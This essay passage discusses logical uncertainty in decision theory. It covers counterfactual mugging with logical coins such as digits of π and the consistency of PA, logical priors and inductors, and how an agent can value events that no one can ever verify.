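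In the logical version, Omega replaces the toss with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega asks Ann for $100 if the digit is even, and the digit is 8. Before calculating it, Ann might give each parity 50% and want to be someone who pays. Afterwards, she knows that the world in which she would have won the $10,000 was never possible.

The forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes that an agent seems to need a fixed "logical prior" if it treats logical uncertainty enough like ordinary probability to bet on digits of π and wants to stick to the plans it would have made in advance. An uncomfortable consequence is that the agent would keep paying even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

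One reader in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replied that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out whether Ann would have paid after *verifying* that it was even, but she could never have verified that by calculating correctly. Nesov answers that Omega can replace the step in her program that computes the parity with one that returns the opposite answer, then see what the rest of the program does. This is easy if the program computes the digit in one place, but it is much less clear what to replace if the fact is "1 is odd", which the program may rely on everywhere.

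Another suggestion is for Omega to compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if it is even, Ann pays" and "if it is even, Ann doesn't pay" are both vacuously true, and Omega would go by whichever has the shorter proof. But when the digit is very easy to compute, both statements may have equally short proofs that rely on its being odd, and it seems unfair to penalise Ann for that. A possible reply is that a logical fact only works as a coin if it is harder to establish than facts about the agent, since nobody would have agreed in advance to pay if 1 = 1.

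*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to grade impossible cases. Each complete theory, consistent or not, is scored by the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A sentence gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. The proposal runs into the same trouble, because Omega still has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of π were different.

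Now suppose the coin is an independent sentence. Omega, which has a halting oracle, asks Ann for $100 if PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, Omega gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid the $100 had it been consistent. This is easier than the digit case in one respect, because PA rules out neither possibility and Ann relies on what Omega tells her instead of verifying it herself. Whichever possibility holds, Omega can run her program on the message "PA is consistent" and see whether it pays.

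Ann no longer has an agreed probability for the coin. If she is 99% sure of Con(PA), a policy of paying is worth 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1. At 99.5%, it loses $49.50. An agent that uses the inductor's price of 70 cents would value the policy at $2,930, because that price gives 30% weight to contradictions that no oracle will ever report. For digits of π, the agent could have checked on many other digits that 50% was about right, but it has no such record for Con(PA).

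If the coin is the continuum hypothesis, a halting oracle doesn't help Omega either. Someone has to decide which half of the offer applies before any money is paid, so Omega would need a payoff rule. The agent would then really be betting on the event that settles the bet under that rule, not on the continuum hypothesis.

### Do unresolvable sentences matter to action?

Mennen's suggestion of pricing only sentences that are sure to be settled assumes that these are enough for practical purposes. Physics appears to be computable, so if an agent can't predict something because it lacks mathematical knowledge, some computation could in principle supply that knowledge. For example, the usual axioms may not settle whether any efficient algorithm breaks a certain code for messages of every length. But for practical purposes it is enough to know whether a program below a certain size can break messages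 of the length people actually send, and a very long search would answer that.

Mennen also hopes that a method ignoring unresolvable sentences might have a computable limit on how long it takes to become accurate, which logical inductors lack.

The objection is that general sentences speed up reasoning about particular ones, as the formula n! lets us find the number of orderings without counting them one by one. Mennen replies in the same exchange that, for any specific n, we already know that counting would settle the matter. A program that estimates which particular claims have short proofs could use the plausibility of the general claim as an intermediate step. The program would be scored in the market only on its success with the particular claims, so the general claim would influence prices without having a price itself.

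This seems right about what a market needs, but it shifts the difficulty to whoever writes a good program of that kind. They have to decide how far to trust general claims, and will want some way of comparing them. The comparison needn't behave like a probability, though. For instance, someone deciding whether to fund a year's search for a contradiction in PA has no use for the 30% that the inductor assigns to "PA is inconsistent".

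### Valuing what nobody can verify

Mennen's argument assumes that Ann cares only about results that could eventually reach her. In the 2020 essay "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", Abram Demski rejects the idea that an agent must be able to calculate the value of a completely described world. He gives the example of an agent that wants a button to be pressed, no matter when. If nobody ever presses it, no finite stretch of history shows this, so no program could determine from the history that the value is zero.

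Demski prefers a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns values directly to events. It requires only that values be consistent with probabilities. This means that if an event can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, its value is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is given the event. An agent can then value "somebody presses the button eventually" without a procedure for checking it, and can revise its values as it thinks, much as a logical inductor revises its prices.

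This doesn't yet give Ann a reason to take the $100 bet. Even if she cares whether PA is consistent, her choice won't affect it, so that part of the value is the same whichever option she takes. We need a case where her choice makes a difference. Suppose she can switch on one of two lamps. The first is dim and will certainly burn forever, which is worth $60 to her. The second is bright, but a program that searches for contradictions in PA will switch it off if it finds one. The second lamp is worth $100 to her if it burns forever and nothing if it ever goes out.

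Ann can choose between the lamps even though no payment will ever settle the choice and no one will ever be able to confirm that the bright lamp burned forever. At 99% she values the bright lamp at $99, and an agent with the inductor's prices values it at $70, so both should choose it. An agent whose inductor priced Con(PA) at 50 cents should choose the dim one, and no later experience would show that it had chosen badly.

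Valuing such events can also lead even a coherent agent to procrastinate forever. An agent that only wants a button pressed eventually loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, as long as it expects to press it then. It can reason the same way every day. It may learn from experience that it never presses the button the next day, but no experience can refute "I will press it someday", so it can keep assigning a high value to a plan it never carries out.

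The disagreement with Mennen largely disappears if Ann cares less about the distant future. Suppose each year of light is worth half as much to her as the year before. The first thirty years then account for all but a tiny fraction of a cent of the bright lamp's $100. PA can settle whether the program finds a contradiction in that time, and a logical inductor's price for "it doesn't" tends to $1. An agent needs a price for Con(PA) itself only if it cares about what happens over an infinite future.
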